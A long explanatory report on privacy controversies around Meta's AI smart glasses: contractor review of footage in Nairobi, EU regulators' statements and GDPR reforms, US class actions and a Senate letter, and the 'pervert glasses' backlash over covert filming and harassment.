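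They confirmed that on second-generation glasses the capture light stays off when the wearer asks Meta AI about their surroundings. On the 2023 model, it glows only dimly. On both models, the light was almost invisible outdoors or in direct sunlight. Some stickers and paints hid it without triggering the safeguard that turns off the camera. The glasses checked for a covered light only at the start of a video, so a wearer could cover it a moment later and keep filming.

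The tests also weaken UploadVR's theory that misheard wake phrases produced many of the intimate pictures. Accidental activations were rare and came from similar-sounding words, such as "metamorphosis", and the glasses could usually detect a mistake and stop recording. They responded almost exclusively to the wearer's own voice, which especially weakens the idea that a voice in a pornographic video could set off the assistant. But with millions of pairs in use, even rare mistakes could regularly produce unwanted pictures.

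The investigators could not see most of what the app sent to Meta because the traffic was encrypted, so their work doesn't show whether European pictures reached Nairobi. PPC Land's account of the data they got back from Meta doesn't mention a list of contractors either.

PPC Land reports that on 27 May 2025, nine months before the Swedish report, Meta began training its AI on Europeans' exchanges with the assistant. Sunglass Hut's staff guide instead gives a 2026 date. Meta used the exchanges for training unless the user objected.

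Hamburg's data protection authority found that Meta will usually lack a legal basis for training AI on recordings of bystanders, according to MLex's *Meta AI Glasses use will usually breach EU privacy rules* (2026). Bystanders can't consent to something they don't know about, and they have no relationship with Meta that would lead them to expect it. For the same reasons, the authority did not think the Cologne court's ruling on public Facebook and Instagram posts helped Meta.

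The authority also thinks that a wearer who leaves AI training on shares legal responsibility with Meta for the bystander's data. On this view, the GDPR's exemption for household activities no longer applies, because the picture has gone to a company that uses it for its own purposes. The wearer in the bedroom example would then have GDPR duties to their partner.

Some case law supports this. The EU's Court of Justice has held that a website operator that installs a Facebook "Like" button shares responsibility for the data the site sends to Facebook. But the operator chooses to install the button for business reasons, whereas a wearer may never have noticed that training was on. The authority would give more leeway to blind and partially sighted wearers, whose need for the assistant might sometimes outweigh a bystander's objections.

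None of this binds Meta, because a decision against the company would normally have to come through Dublin.

### The European board's statement

On 13 October 2026 the EDPB adopted its own statement on smart glasses. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, had wanted a European approach and said in *Smart glasses*, an announcement of its action plan, that it would take the subject to the EDPB. By August, regulators were preparing a text on transparency, consent and safeguards, according to *EU privacy regulators eye common approach to risks of AI-enabled smart glasses* (Brandstätter and Howse, 2026).

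The European Data Protection Board's document is eight pages long. It does not name any manufacturer or bind any company (Rijo, 2026, *EDPB says smart glasses makers can't rely on wearers*), and the board calls its views preliminary. But national authorities wrote it together, so a company that ignores it can expect to face the same arguments in an investigation.

The board puts most of the responsibility for bystanders on companies. A company whose AI analyses a picture to answer the wearer's question can be a controller even when the wearer is exempt. The board says such a company "should not rely on the users' actions" to inform other people in the picture. Meta therefore couldn't meet its duties just by advising wearers to tell their partners about the glasses.

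The EDPB is less strict with wearers than Hamburg. It wants the household exemption to stay narrow, but gives private use of the translation feature as an example of what the exemption covers. Its paragraphs on the exemption do not discuss wearers who have left AI training on, so the disagreement with Hamburg remains unresolved.

Informing bystanders is much harder. The board doubts that a privacy notice can do it, because the manufacturer has no contact with them. It also considers current recording lights inadequate. *Smart Glasses Film Strangers* (SmarterArticles, 2026) quotes a footnote about the risk that people could mistake a white LED for "a reflection or solar glare". *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage* (Soares, 2026) cites a survey by HateAid, a German group that supports victims of online abuse, in which 61% of adults did not recognise the light on the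 glasses as a recording signal.

The board suggests brighter lights, sounds, spoken commands, phone alerts for people who want them, and frames that look less like ordinary glasses. It wants the warnings to be hard to disable. Meta has argued that people would stop noticing a light that came on for every question to the assistant. That could be true, but bystanders get no warning without a signal, and a sound or a different colour for AI use would avoid the problem.

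These measures would hardly have helped the woman in the bedside-table clip unless she knew what the signal meant. A sound would probably have worked better than a light, since she may not have been looking at the glasses.

The board does not rule out legitimate interests as a legal basis for AI training. But it thinks this "would be particularly difficult to demonstrate" for bystanders' data, because bystanders wouldn't expect their data to be used for training. Asking for their consent afterwards would not help, because consent has to come before the recording.

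The EDPB does not mention human review in its press release, but its passage on legitimate interests probably covers it. The board has the same doubts about commercial uses that go beyond the service the wearer asked for, and a contractor checking an answer after the wearer has received it is such a use. It would have been useful for the board to say so, since a bystander might mind a stranger seeing the picture more than a model learning from it.

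Alongside the statement, the board published *The connected gaze*, a report it had commissioned from the sociologist Yann Bruna. Bruna (2026) interviewed 22 people, seven of whom used smart glasses, between March and August 2026. The users liked filming without having to take out a phone. Some people also saw the glasses as a way to collect evidence against others, and some non-users were torn between resisting the glasses and wishing they had had a pair during an incident.

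His sample is too small to show how common these attitudes are, and he found most of the users through online groups for owners, who may be keener than average. He has a section on the capture light but none on human review. The board stresses that the views are his. His most relevant finding for the Nairobi case is that knowledge of the technology varies widely, so a safeguard that depends on finding a setting or recognising a small light will protect some people much less than others.

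The Dutch data protection authority went further than the board on 19 November. After examining six models, it advised people not to buy AI camera glasses for general use for now and urged venue owners to ban them, Soares reports, but shops can still sell them.

### Five countries ask for a common position

Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain want the EU to agree on a common approach to smart glasses, Soares reports. They mentioned facial recognition, gaps in the protection of bystanders and new forms of violence against women. Henna Virkkunen, an executive vice-president of the European Commission, responded at a meeting of EU ministers at the start of December that the glasses' benefits for medicine and people with disabilities did not exempt them from EU law. But she expressed confidence in the existing rules.

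The call has no legal force, and the Commission did not announce a new law. Governments can ask for legislation, but in most areas only the Commission can propose it. Virkkunen's answer is reasonable if judged only by the wording of the GDPR. Regulators in Hamburg and on the European board applied it to the glasses without new powers, and both found serious problems with training AI on bystanders' data.

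The five countries have a better argument about enforcement, because nine months after the Swedish report, no EU authority had publicly established whether Europeans' pictures had gone to Sama. The GDPR also has no simple rule that regulators can apply to the design of a recording light. A common technical standard could provide one, and the EDPB encourages the industry to develop such a standard.

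### Proposed changes to the GDPR

While regulators were questioning the use of glasses footage for AI training, EU governments were working on changes to EU law that could make such training easier to justify. The Commission proposed the changes in November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Ministers in the Council of the EU agreed their position on 21 October 2026, eight days after the EDPB's statement. The Council and the European Parliament must still agree on a final text before the changes can become law.

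One of the changes would explicitly recognise legitimate interest as a legal basis for AI training, which companies already rely on. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft for public consultation, accept that it can apply to training if a company meets the existing conditions. The Cologne court accepted it for public posts. Recognising it in the GDPR would give companies more certainty, but would not by itself excuse them from weighing their interests against those of a bystander.

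The Council also replaced the Commission's proposed unconditional right to object to AI training with a reference to Article 21 of the present GDPR. Under that article, someone who objects to a use based on legitimate interests must give reasons related to their own situation, and the company can continue if it shows compelling grounds that outweigh the person's interests. If the objection is to direct marketing, the company always has to stop, as it would have for AI training under the Commission's proposal.

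Europeans do not now have an unconditional right to object to AI training on their data, so reports that the Council would remove that right can mislead. The Council's text would omit this new protection, leaving Europeans roughly where they are. Meta already offers them a form for objecting, but the law would not oblige it to accept every objection.

Supporters say the package would reduce GDPR compliance work and "consent fatigue", the tendency to click through requests without reading them. IoT M2M Council's *EU EDPB tightens IoT data collection clause* describes these as the Commission's aims. Another argument for the package is that nobody can get consent from everyone who walks past a camera. A strict consent rule could therefore stop companies from training on realistic footage of public places, which could leave blind wearers with a worse assistant.

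Critics think the changes would give companies too much freedom. Kleanthi Sardeli of noyb told Soares that the Council's text would let companies continue training "without obstacles". That overstates it, since a company would still have to justify using people's data. But she is right that making people give reasons puts them at a disadvantage, because the company knows far more about its own systems. Digital Watch's *EU pressures Meta over alleged smart glasses privacy breaches* reports that members of the European Parliament asked the Commission in March to examine whether the package would weaken privacy protections.

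The dispute over the right to object may make little difference to people filmed by the glasses. Anna-Lena von Hodenberg, who runs HateAid, told Soares that the first hurdle is knowing that someone has filmed you. The partner in the bedroom could not use even an unconditional right to object without first learning that Meta had the picture. Wearers would benefit more, because they at least know they use the assistant, but Meta's September setting already lets them keep new pictures out of training.

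The Council's text could strengthen Meta's case for training on some pictures, such as one where a stranger walks through the background while the wearer asks about a building, particularly if Meta blurred the stranger's face first. Legitimate interest would still not be enough for a picture of people having sex, because the GDPR's separate ban on using sensitive data would also apply.

The Commission's original proposal also contained an exception to that ban for sensitive data that ends up in an AI training set despite a company's efforts to keep it out. The company would have to remove any such data it finds or, if removal would take disproportionate effort, keep the data from affecting the system's output or reaching other people. If the final law includes such an exception, Meta could argue that intimate footage got in despite its efforts. It would then have to show that its filters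 were a serious effort and that it removed the footage once annotators had recognised what was in it.

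## The class action in California and the Senate inquiry

On 4 March 2026, five days after the Swedish newspapers published, Gina Bartone of New Jersey and Mateo Canu of Los Angeles sued Meta and Luxottica of America in the federal court in San Francisco. Luxottica of America is part of EssilorLuxottica. Bartone had bought her glasses on Meta's website and Canu his at Sunglass Hut.

The plaintiffs want to represent everyone in the United States who bought the glasses. In a class action, a few named plaintiffs sue on behalf of a large group, but only if the judge agrees that the group's claims are similar enough to decide together. As of early December 2026, there were no reports that Judge Edward Chen, who has the case, had ruled on that question. Nobody has proved any of the allegations in court.

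### What the buyers say they lost

MediaLaws' *Designed for Privacy?* points out that the first complaint was more about advertising than privacy. Bartone and Canu said they had relied on slogans such as "designed for privacy, controlled by you". They said they would have paid less for the glasses, or not bought them, if they had known that contractors might view the footage.

The plaintiffs sued under three California laws. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, the False Advertising Law bans untrue or misleading advertising, and the Consumers Legal Remedies Act bans misrepresenting a product's qualities. Bartone also sued under New Jersey's Consumer Fraud Act. Both plaintiffs claimed fraud. They also claimed breach of contract, arguing that Meta's privacy promises were a term of the sale. They asked for compensation, punitive damages and an order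 requiring the companies to run advertisements correcting the earlier ones.

Under this approach, the buyers don't have to show that anyone in Nairobi saw their pictures. If they overpaid, they lost money when they bought the glasses, even if they never recorded anything private. California's Supreme Court accepted similar reasoning in 2011, in a case about locks falsely labelled "Made in U.S.A." It held that someone who bought a lock because of the label had lost money, even if the lock worked.

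The buyers must still show that the slogans would probably mislead a reasonable consumer, and the named plaintiffs must show that they relied on those slogans. For fraud, they must also prove that Meta knew its statements were false or hid something it had a duty to reveal. Meta could call "designed for privacy" puffery, the legal term for praise too vague to rely on. That defense would be harder to make for "You're in control of your data and content", another line the plaintiffs cite, because a court can check whether it was true.

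The plaintiffs also need to put a price on the missing privacy. Experts in such cases often ask people to choose between versions of a product with different features and prices, then estimate how much less it would have sold for if buyers had known the truth. Suppose that knowing about human review would have cut the price of a $299 pair by 10%, an invented figure. Each buyer would have overpaid by about $30, which is too little to sue over alone, but a million buyers would have overpaid by about $30 million.

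The plaintiffs note that sales tripled in 2025 while Meta was promoting privacy. This is weak evidence that promoting privacy increased sales, because Meta also launched several new models that year.

The first complaint also objected that buyers couldn't use the assistant without accepting human review. The plaintiffs argued that anyone unwilling to accept the data collection was left with a "$299 to $799 pair of sunglass frames". That is an exaggeration, since the glasses can still take photos and play music without Meta AI.

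### What wearers must prove about their own footage

Other wearers soon sued. Peter Canady filed a case in the same federal court on 11 March under federal and state wiretapping laws, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta, Luxottica Again Sued Over AI Smart Glasses Video Sharing* (2026). Aimee Stearns and Eric Yepez sued Sama as well as Meta and Luxottica in the *Stearns v Meta Samasource and Luxottica complaint* (2026). *Tim Burman vs Meta Platforms* (2026), filed in a Los Angeles state court, added claims under laws against unauthorised access to computers and stored messages.

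On 26 March, Bartone and Canu's lawyers expanded their case to 19 plaintiffs. In the *Bartone v Meta and Luxottica first amended complaint* (2026), Clarkson, Hart and colleagues added a privacy claim for people who had used the glasses. They say that Meta intercepted and recorded wearers' private moments and passed them to contractors without consent.

This claim depends much more on what happened to each person's pictures. The lawyers allege that Meta sent private footage from Bartone's glasses to Sama, but only "on information and belief", meaning that she believes it but doesn't know it first-hand. American courts often accept such allegations at the start of a case if the defendant holds the evidence, as Meta does here. To win, however, she would need stronger evidence, such as a record showing that an annotator opened one of her pictures.

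The plaintiffs could get such records through discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant documents. They would want to know which accounts the reviewed pictures came from, which feature took them and who opened them. Meta may not have kept all of this, and Sama, which is closing down, may have some of it.

The complaint goes beyond the evidence in places. Clarkson and colleagues allege that strangers received snippets of people's lives "each time users activated the device", but by default ordinary photos and videos don't reach Meta. They also allege that Sama's annotators lost their jobs if they raised concerns, but the annotators told the Swedish newspapers that they feared this, and Sama announced its redundancies three weeks after the lawyers filed the complaint.

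The lawyers also call the glasses "an unreasonably dangerous product", citing risks such as identity theft, extortion and kidnapping. This is one of their weaker arguments, because product-defect claims usually require an injury or damage to property, and nobody has shown that footage from Nairobi led to any of those crimes. The plaintiffs have not dropped it. Insurance Business' *New Meta smart glasses class action could test where privacy claims land* (2026) describes a later, 230-page version of the suit as combining wiretapping and product-defect theories.

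### Why the bystanders' claim is different

On 31 August, the plaintiffs amended the complaint again to include people who had never bought or worn the glasses but say the glasses recorded them. MLex's *In US privacy suit over Meta AI smart glasses, amended claims filed* (2026) gives the date. The amended complaint expands the March case, though Hong calls it a new lawsuit in places.

*Meta faces lawsuit over Ray-Ban glasses and privacy concerns* (Shahid, 2026) describes a 230-page suit by more than 70 people in the same court, very probably this one. The plaintiffs also want to stop Meta from adding biometric tools, such as face recognition, to the glasses. By October, Law360's *Meta Smart Glasses Suit Will Test Privacy Law For Bystanders* was calling the case "consolidated", meaning the court was handling several suits together.

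Bystanders need to rely on privacy and recording law, where it matters less what Meta promised its customers. Advertising law is of little use to them because they bought nothing, so they can't claim that they overpaid or that they relied on Meta's slogans when buying.

In one respect, bystanders are in a better position than wearers, because they never accepted Meta's terms for the glasses. The lawyers, quoted by Hong, argue that even a bystander who notices the glasses and agrees to be recorded "cannot have consented to the mass amalgamation of their data". This is a good point, because someone who lets a friend film them at a party has not agreed to let Meta's contractors review the footage.

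Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta Hit With Sweeping New Claims*, quotes the complaint's broader claim that "no bystanders anywhere" had an opportunity to consent. That goes too far, since some people have probably read about human review and still agreed to be filmed for a friend's question to the assistant. But Meta would find it hard to show that many people had done so.

One possible claim is intrusion, which in California requires someone to have deliberately intruded on a private matter in a way that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. The woman in the bedside-table clip would have a strong case that the intrusion was highly offensive. Meta could argue that it wasn't deliberate because the company never meant to collect such footage. She could answer that Meta deliberately built a system that collects whatever is in front of the camera and shows some of it to people. A stranger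 crossing a park behind the wearer would have a much weaker case, because anyone in the park could see them.

The federal Wiretap Act usually allows recording if one person in the conversation agrees to it. When a wearer asks Meta AI a question, the wearer has agreed, and Meta may count as a party to the conversation. A bystander's claim would be stronger if the glasses were lying on a table and recorded other people talking, because none of the speakers would have agreed.

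California law is stricter and requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent to being recorded. It allows $5,000 per violation without proof of financial loss, which could help people who paid nothing for the glasses. But the law covers "communications", and it isn't clear that a picture of someone undressing qualifies. In 1989 a California appeal court held that secretly videotaping sex could fall under the law. In 2000 another held that taking silent still pictures did not. Footage from Live AI, which includes sound, might therefore be covered, while a still picture sent with a question might not. Meta could also argue that California law doesn't protect someone recorded in another state, such as Ohio.

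The hardest thing for most bystanders to prove may be that they were in the footage. Unlike wearers, who at least know when they used the assistant, bystanders might not know that the glasses were on, who was wearing them or whether Meta received anything. Searching Meta's files for bystanders' faces would involve the kind of technology the plaintiffs want the court to ban from the glasses. The plaintiffs might do better to start with wearers who remember a particular occasion and can say who else was there.

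This could also make it difficult to treat bystanders as one class. People expect much more privacy in a bedroom than on a pavement, and some bystanders will have agreed to the recording. The judge might accept a narrower group, such as people recorded inside a home whose pictures a contractor reviewed.

An expert named Hall told Fortune in March that bystanders are most at risk and that American privacy laws are "not designed to protect those people". That is largely true of laws that let customers manage their own data, but claims for intrusion don't require the person to be a customer.

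### How Meta is likely to defend itself

"We disagree with these allegations and will fight them," a Meta spokesperson told Hong. The spokesperson also repeated Meta's earlier justification for human review, which suggests a defence based on disclosure, though Meta may use several others.

#### Disclosure in the terms

Meta can say that it disclosed human review to customers in its terms. The plaintiffs' lawyers answer that the disclosure was too vague to mean much, especially for pictures. According to MediaLaws, they relied on the passage about voice in the glasses' privacy policy. Meta's AI terms go further, so the plaintiffs can't simply say that Meta disclosed nothing.

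It is less clear whether terms several links away can make up for a misleading advertisement. In 2008 the federal appeals court for California rejected a similar defence in a case about fruit snacks for toddlers. It held that a company couldn't use the small print on the side of a box to correct a misleading impression on the front. In 2023 the same court was more lenient about a shampoo label, holding that a court may consider the text on the back of a package if the front is merely ambiguous.

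Much could therefore depend on whether "controlled by you" misleads people or only leaves them unsure what they control. It seems misleading for pictures sent to Meta AI, since wearers couldn't use the assistant and also keep those pictures from reviewers. The small print in the shampoo case was also on the bottle, where a shopper could read it before paying.

Meta has since given wearers a setting that blocks human review of new pictures. Under federal evidence rules, the plaintiffs generally can't use a later improvement to prove that the earlier product was faulty. But if Meta denied that it could have offered this choice, they could use the setting to show that it could.

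#### Consent

Meta can argue that wearers agreed to human review when they accepted its terms. *Wiretapping Suit Meets Triple Defeat* (Lia, 2026) describes a case in which this defence succeeded early for another company, and concludes that consent based on a privacy policy can still defeat a claim before any evidence is exchanged. In a separate suit over Facebook users' voice data, a California judge said that Meta's terms would be "controlling", according to Law360's *Meta 'Voiceprint' Privacy Suit Turns On Use Terms, Judge Says*.

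A wearer who accepts that reviewers may check a question about a plant, however, has not clearly agreed to let them watch footage from a session the wearer had forgotten about. Accidental recordings would be even harder for Meta to defend. Law360's *Meta Glasses Record Convos Without Being Asked, Suit Says* reports that a wearer filed a separate class action in October, alleging that his glasses recorded several conversations although he had not said the wake phrase. Hamburg's tests found that such mistakes were rare, but a rare mistake would be enough for the wearer's own claim.

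Bystanders did not accept the terms for the glasses. Many of them have Facebook or Instagram accounts, so Meta might point to the terms for those services. Meta seems unlikely to persuade the court that someone who joined Instagram to share holiday photos agreed to let contractors view pictures taken by another person's glasses.

#### Arbitration

Many American companies require customers to take disputes to a private arbitrator, usually one at a time. If the terms that wearers accepted include this requirement, Meta could ask Judge Chen to enforce it. That could end the class action for them, and few people would go to arbitration over $30. Nothing reported so far suggests that Meta has done so.

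Even a valid arbitration clause generally wouldn't force bystanders who never agreed to it out of court. In 2017 California's Supreme Court held that a company can't make customers give up the right to seek an order that protects the public, such as one stopping a misleading advertisement. Luxottica might also have trouble using the clause, because the contract is between Meta and the wearer.

#### No proof of injury

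Federal courts can hear a case only if the plaintiffs have suffered a real injury. In 2021 the US Supreme Court applied this rule strictly to a class of 8,185 people whose credit files wrongly flagged them as possible terrorists. It allowed damages claims over those files only for the 1,853 people whose reports had gone to other businesses. The Court found that the others had not yet been harmed enough, because their files had stayed in the credit bureau's computers.

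Meta could make the same distinction between wearers whose pictures a contractor saw and those whose pictures were only stored on its servers. The comparison isn't exact, since secretly collecting a private picture can be harmful in itself, but plaintiffs who can't show that anyone viewed their footage would be more vulnerable to this argument. Lia writes that courts in wiretapping cases still want facts showing that the information disclosed was "highly offensive". A picture of someone on the toilet plainly meets that standard, unlike a picture of a plant.

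Judges in other privacy cases against Meta have ruled both for and against the company. One dismissed a suit about data from California's motor vehicle department because the plaintiffs hadn't shown that Meta received anything personal or embarrassing, according to Law360's *Meta Beats Calif. Drivers' DMV Data Collection Suit*. Law360's *Meta Fails To Knock Out BIPA Voiceprint Privacy Claims* reports that another judge let an Illinois woman continue with a claim over her voice recordings, and that it was still in dispute whether Meta could identify her from them.

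The defence that the plaintiffs suffered no real injury is weakest against the buyers, because overpaying is a financial loss. Their claim may therefore last longer than the privacy claims, although it concerns a much smaller harm. If a federal judge accepted this defence against the privacy plaintiffs, some could try again in a California state court, where the rules on who may sue are less strict.

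### Where the case stands

Meta had not filed a formal defence by May, according to MediaLaws, and the court had scheduled its first case management conference for 5 June. The plaintiffs' lawyers replaced their complaint at the end of August with a new set of claims for Meta to answer. No ruling on a motion to dismiss had been reported by early December.

If the judge refuses to dismiss the case, the plaintiffs would be able to seek Meta's records, which could answer questions that the Swedish reporters couldn't. Meta might prefer to settle before handing them over, and the public might never see them. A refusal would not mean that Meta had done anything wrong, because at that stage a judge generally assumes that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true and decides whether the alleged conduct would be illegal.

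### The letter from Wyden and Markey

Two Democratic senators, Ron Wyden of Oregon and Edward Markey of Massachusetts, asked for some of the same information in a letter to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in late October. Law360's *Meta Faces Senate Inquiry Over AI Glasses Privacy Risks* dates the inquiry to Thursday 29 October. Cole (2026), in *Senators Demand Meta Answer for 'Pervert Glasses' Following 404 Media Investigation*, says they sent the letter the day before.

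The senators accused Meta of selling a product "tailor-made for invading the privacy of its users and bystanders" (Mangalam, 2026, *Senators send stern letter to Meta over privacy risks*). Besides the Nairobi case, they cited 404 Media's 2025 investigation into men who used the glasses to film and harass massage workers. Those men meant to record and publish someone else, whereas in the Nairobi case the wearer may not have known that the camera was on, and the people watching were Meta's contractors. A brighter recording light could help with deliberate filming of others but would do little about who reviews the footage.

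The senators asked what imagery Meta uses to train AI. They wrote that using intimate pictures to develop AI is "itself an invasion of privacy" if the people in them haven't agreed, and that most bystanders haven't. They also objected to Meta keeping such pictures for training, because the longer it keeps them, the more chances people have to see or misuse them.

They accepted that human review could be reasonable when the person in the picture had knowingly asked for a service that needed it, but said that showing unsuspecting people's intimate moments to strangers for AI training was "quite another" matter. The distinction is useful, but much of the work in Nairobi doesn't fit clearly into either category. An annotator who checks whether the assistant named a plant correctly isn't providing the answer the wearer asked for, and may not be training a model either.

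The senators also asked what safeguards Meta has against capturing, disclosing or processing intimate images without consent, and whether people can have data about them deleted.

Their most revealing question may be whether Meta, in its safety testing, had specifically assessed how people could use the glasses for voyeurism or to take intimate pictures without consent. An assessment might show that Meta foresaw the problem, but without one, Meta would have to explain why it hadn't checked before selling millions of cameras that people wear at home.

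Mangalam gives 25 November as the deadline for a reply. It is unclear whether Meta replied by then. Companies sometimes answer such letters privately, and the senators can decide whether to publish the replies.

Meta had no legal duty to answer the letter from Wyden and Markey, even though Law360 calls it the start of an investigation. Two senators acting alone can't force a company to hand over documents or send a witness. That takes a subpoena, a legally binding demand that a Senate committee or subcommittee can issue. Wyden and Markey belonged to the minority party and chaired no committee, so they would have needed help from Republicans to get one. If a company defies a committee's subpoena, the Senate can refer the matter for prosecution or ask a court to enforce the subpoena.

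Meta also might not face the usual criminal penalties for misleading Congress if it gave the two senators a false answer. The federal law on false statements covers investigations under the authority of a committee or other congressional office, and a letter from individual members may not qualify. Meta would still have a strong reason to be accurate, because the California plaintiffs could use its answer against it.

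The senators can publicise a refusal by Meta to answer, question its executives at hearings, propose a law or ask the Federal Trade Commission to act. The commission can demand documents, and it has already brought a case against Ring over employees who watched customers' home videos. Under a privacy settlement that took effect in 2020, Meta must review the privacy risks of new products before launching them and keep a record of its decisions. The commission could seek the safety assessments of the glasses by asking for these records, without waiting for Meta to answer the senators.

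## The backlash against "pervert glasses"

By the time Wyden and Markey wrote to Zuckerberg, headline writers were commonly calling his product "pervert glasses". People use the name to complain both that wearers secretly film others and that Meta's contractors see what wearers send to the assistant. The Nairobi report helped spread the name, but covert filming appears to have caused more of the backlash that followed.

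### Where the name came from

It is unclear who first used the name. In *People Are Calling Meta Ray-Bans “Pervert Glasses”*, an early article on the technology site Futurism, Tangermann described Bluesky users adopting it after the Swedish report. One was glad that people were "settling on the term", which suggests that it was already in use. Another wanted everyone to keep saying it until "our Facebook aunties" did too, so some of the spread was deliberate.

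These early posts mixed the two complaints. Some users wrote of "Mark Zuckerberg's pervert glasses", which puts the blame on the company. One asked for technology that would "protect me from creeps", which sounds more like a worry about wearers. The Mary Sue's *Social Media Turns on Meta’s Pervert Glasses* also covered both the contractors' work and the men who film themselves trying to pick up women. It quoted the comedian Michael Spicer, who used the name in place of "wearable tech".

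The name then spread beyond Bluesky. This Week in Security's *Reframing smart glasses as 'pervert glasses'*, a newsletter article, deliberately adopted it and pointed out that people nearby can't automatically opt out of being recorded. In July, activists in London replaced advertisements for the glasses with spoofs. MediaPost's *Meta Responds To 'Pervert Glasses' Backlash* (2026) identifies them as the group Everyone Hates Elon. Rao (2026) reports in *Only Ray-Ban execs can see the humor in 'pervert' smart glasses ad* that a Ray-Ban executive replied with a laughing emoji. By late September, NBC News had asked Zuckerberg about the name in an interview, as Smalls (2026) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg Downplays Ray-Ban Meta's "Pervert Glasses" Criticism*.

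### How much of it began in Nairobi

The Economist's *How tech firms hope to beat the backlash against ‘pervert glasses’* (2026) traces the name to videos of men secretly recording and harassing women. "Pervert" fits those men much better than it fits the people in the Nairobi case, which may be why people increasingly used it that way. In Nairobi, the annotators were looking at the footage because it was their job, and many of the wearers were the ones undressing.

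Concern about covert filming is also older than the Nairobi report. Gizmodo predicted a backlash, apparently in the autumn of 2025, because the glasses are discreet and few people know what the light means. In March 2026, soon after the Swedish newspapers published, WIRED reported that pickup artists and aspiring influencers were secretly filming women with the glasses. The effects of the two stories are hard to separate because they appeared so close together.

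Criticism grew again in July, when "Meta Glasses" repeatedly trended on Threads, Meta's social network. Engadget's *The Meta Glasses backlash is changing how (or if) people use them* links this to the launch of a cheaper range and to reports about facial recognition, not to the annotators. In Sataua's *Instagram cracks down on growing 'pervert glasses' problem with Meta Ray-Bans* (2026), Thorin Klosowski of the Electronic Frontier Foundation told Fortune that earlier concerns had centred on Meta's data practices, but people were now equally worried about how wearers behave.

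A backlash would probably have come even without the Nairobi report, though perhaps later and under a milder name. There appears to be no published survey of which of the two complaints matters more to critics.

The difference matters because the remedies have little overlap. A brighter light on the glasses wouldn't stop a contractor from opening a picture, and the setting that blocks human review wouldn't stop a man from posting his videos on Instagram. The Irish Times (2026) treats the contractors as a problem for the wearer and covert filming as a problem for everyone else. That is slightly too simple, since contractors also see people who weren't wearing the glasses, such as the woman in the bedside-table clip.

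### Women who found themselves online

A man wearing Meta's glasses secretly filmed Toluwa Omitowoju, who found out when friends and people she hadn't talked to in years sent her the video. She told CBS News that it had probably received more than 200,000 views across several platforms (*Woman covertly filmed by Meta AI smart glasses*, 2026).

Another woman told the BBC that strangers harassed her for weeks after a man posted a video he had filmed with the glasses. Her phone number appeared with it, and callers bombarded her, including one who asked whether she knew how stupid she was. Men also came to her workplace, repeated lines from the video and demanded her social media details. Her case appears in 404 Media's *Researchers Show How Meta's 'Pervert Glasses' Are Used to Harass Women*, an article mainly about a University of Sydney study.

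For that study, Joanne Gray, Marcus Carter and Ben Egliston collected 350 Instagram videos posted between September 2023 and March 2026. Each showed someone approaching women in public or semi-public places with no sign that the women had invited it. The researchers found that harassment tended to be more severe when the filming was more covert. The people who posted the videos had left comments open on 93.3% of them, and many commenters blamed the women for being rude.

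The study can't show how common such filming is, because the researchers searched for hashtags and keywords that pickup artists use. They also included videos that looked staged, because they often couldn't tell staged videos from real ones. A staged video has no unsuspecting victim, though it may still encourage imitators. The correlation between hidden cameras and worse behavior doesn't prove that the cameras cause it, since men who intend to harass women may prefer a camera that women won't notice.

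Some online news influencers also use the glasses as hidden cameras, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Reporters have long filmed undercover, sometimes for good reasons, but in a newsroom, an editor would normally decide whether the story justified it.

### Criminal investigations in France

On 18 September, Reuters reported that Paris prosecutors had recently opened at least one criminal investigation after complaints of sexual harassment by men who film women in the street with smart glasses and post the videos online. Prosecutors did not name the brand, according to Týden.cz's *Chytré brýle se stávají nástrojem obtěžování* (2026), so it isn't certain that Meta's glasses were involved. Meta replied that it had built privacy protections into its glasses from the start, and EssilorLuxottica declined to comment.

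Four days later, the prosecutors spoke of several investigations, according to B.T.'s *Frankrig undersøger brug af intelligente briller til at filme kvinder* (2026), which cites the news agency AFP. Loupia (2026) writes in *Lunettes connectées* that the men had posted the videos on TikTok to humiliate the women.

The Paris prosecutors' cybercrime unit had tested smart glasses about two weeks before the Reuters report, to learn what crimes people could commit with them, according to IT之家's *智能眼镜疑似被用来实施性骚扰行为，巴黎检方展开刑事调查* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Reuters story. The summary adds that France's CNIL had received fewer than ten complaints about the glasses at work, though more companies were asking whether they could ban them.

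Under French law, recording someone's image in a private place without consent carries up to a year in prison and a fine of up to €45,000. The law would fit a case like the bedside-table clip if the wearer had filmed on purpose. It is less useful to a woman filmed on a pavement, because a pavement is a public place. In such cases, prosecutors may have to rely on harassment law or the separate ban on recording private conversations.

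### HateAid's complaint in Germany

In August the German group HateAid filed a criminal complaint against the companies that make and sell the glasses, not the people who misuse them. It named Meta, parts of EssilorLuxottica and four retailers: Fielmann, Apollo-Optik, Mister Spex and MediaMarkt. Andersen (2026) reports in *Polisanmälan mot Meta* that prosecutors at ZIT, a Frankfurt unit for digital crime, were assessing whether to open a full investigation. No charges had been made public by early December.

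HateAid argues that the glasses break German law because they make covert filming possible. The relevant provision is very probably section 8 of the TDDDG, Germany's law on privacy in telecommunications and digital services. It bans devices that look like everyday objects and are particularly suited to, and intended for, secretly recording people's images or private speech. Making or selling one is punishable by up to two years in prison.

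In 2017 Germany's telecommunications regulator, the BNetzA, used an earlier version of this rule against Cayla, a talking doll with a hidden microphone. Shops had to stop selling the doll, and the regulator told parents to destroy the ones they had. The rule also bans possession, so a finding that Meta's glasses were illegal spying devices could affect every owner in Germany.

HateAid has a good argument that the glasses can record unnoticed, and Hamburg's tests of the capture light later supported it. It is harder to show that they are *intended* for secret recording, because Meta can point to the light and to the many owners who use the glasses for music and phone calls.

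The BNetzA appears to favour Meta's reading for now. It has warned about products that can record unnoticed, but it allows smart glasses if they clearly indicate recording, for example with a light. In August it said it was watching the market but not investigating any specific violation. The case could therefore depend on whether the light is a clear enough signal, since many people miss it.

### The facial recognition code

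Facial recognition would make covert filming more dangerous. The woman in the BBC's report received calls because her phone number appeared with the video. Glasses that could identify strangers might give the wearer a woman's name before she spoke. In April, 75 civil liberties organisations urged Meta to drop its plans for the technology, warning that it would make stalking and harassment easier.

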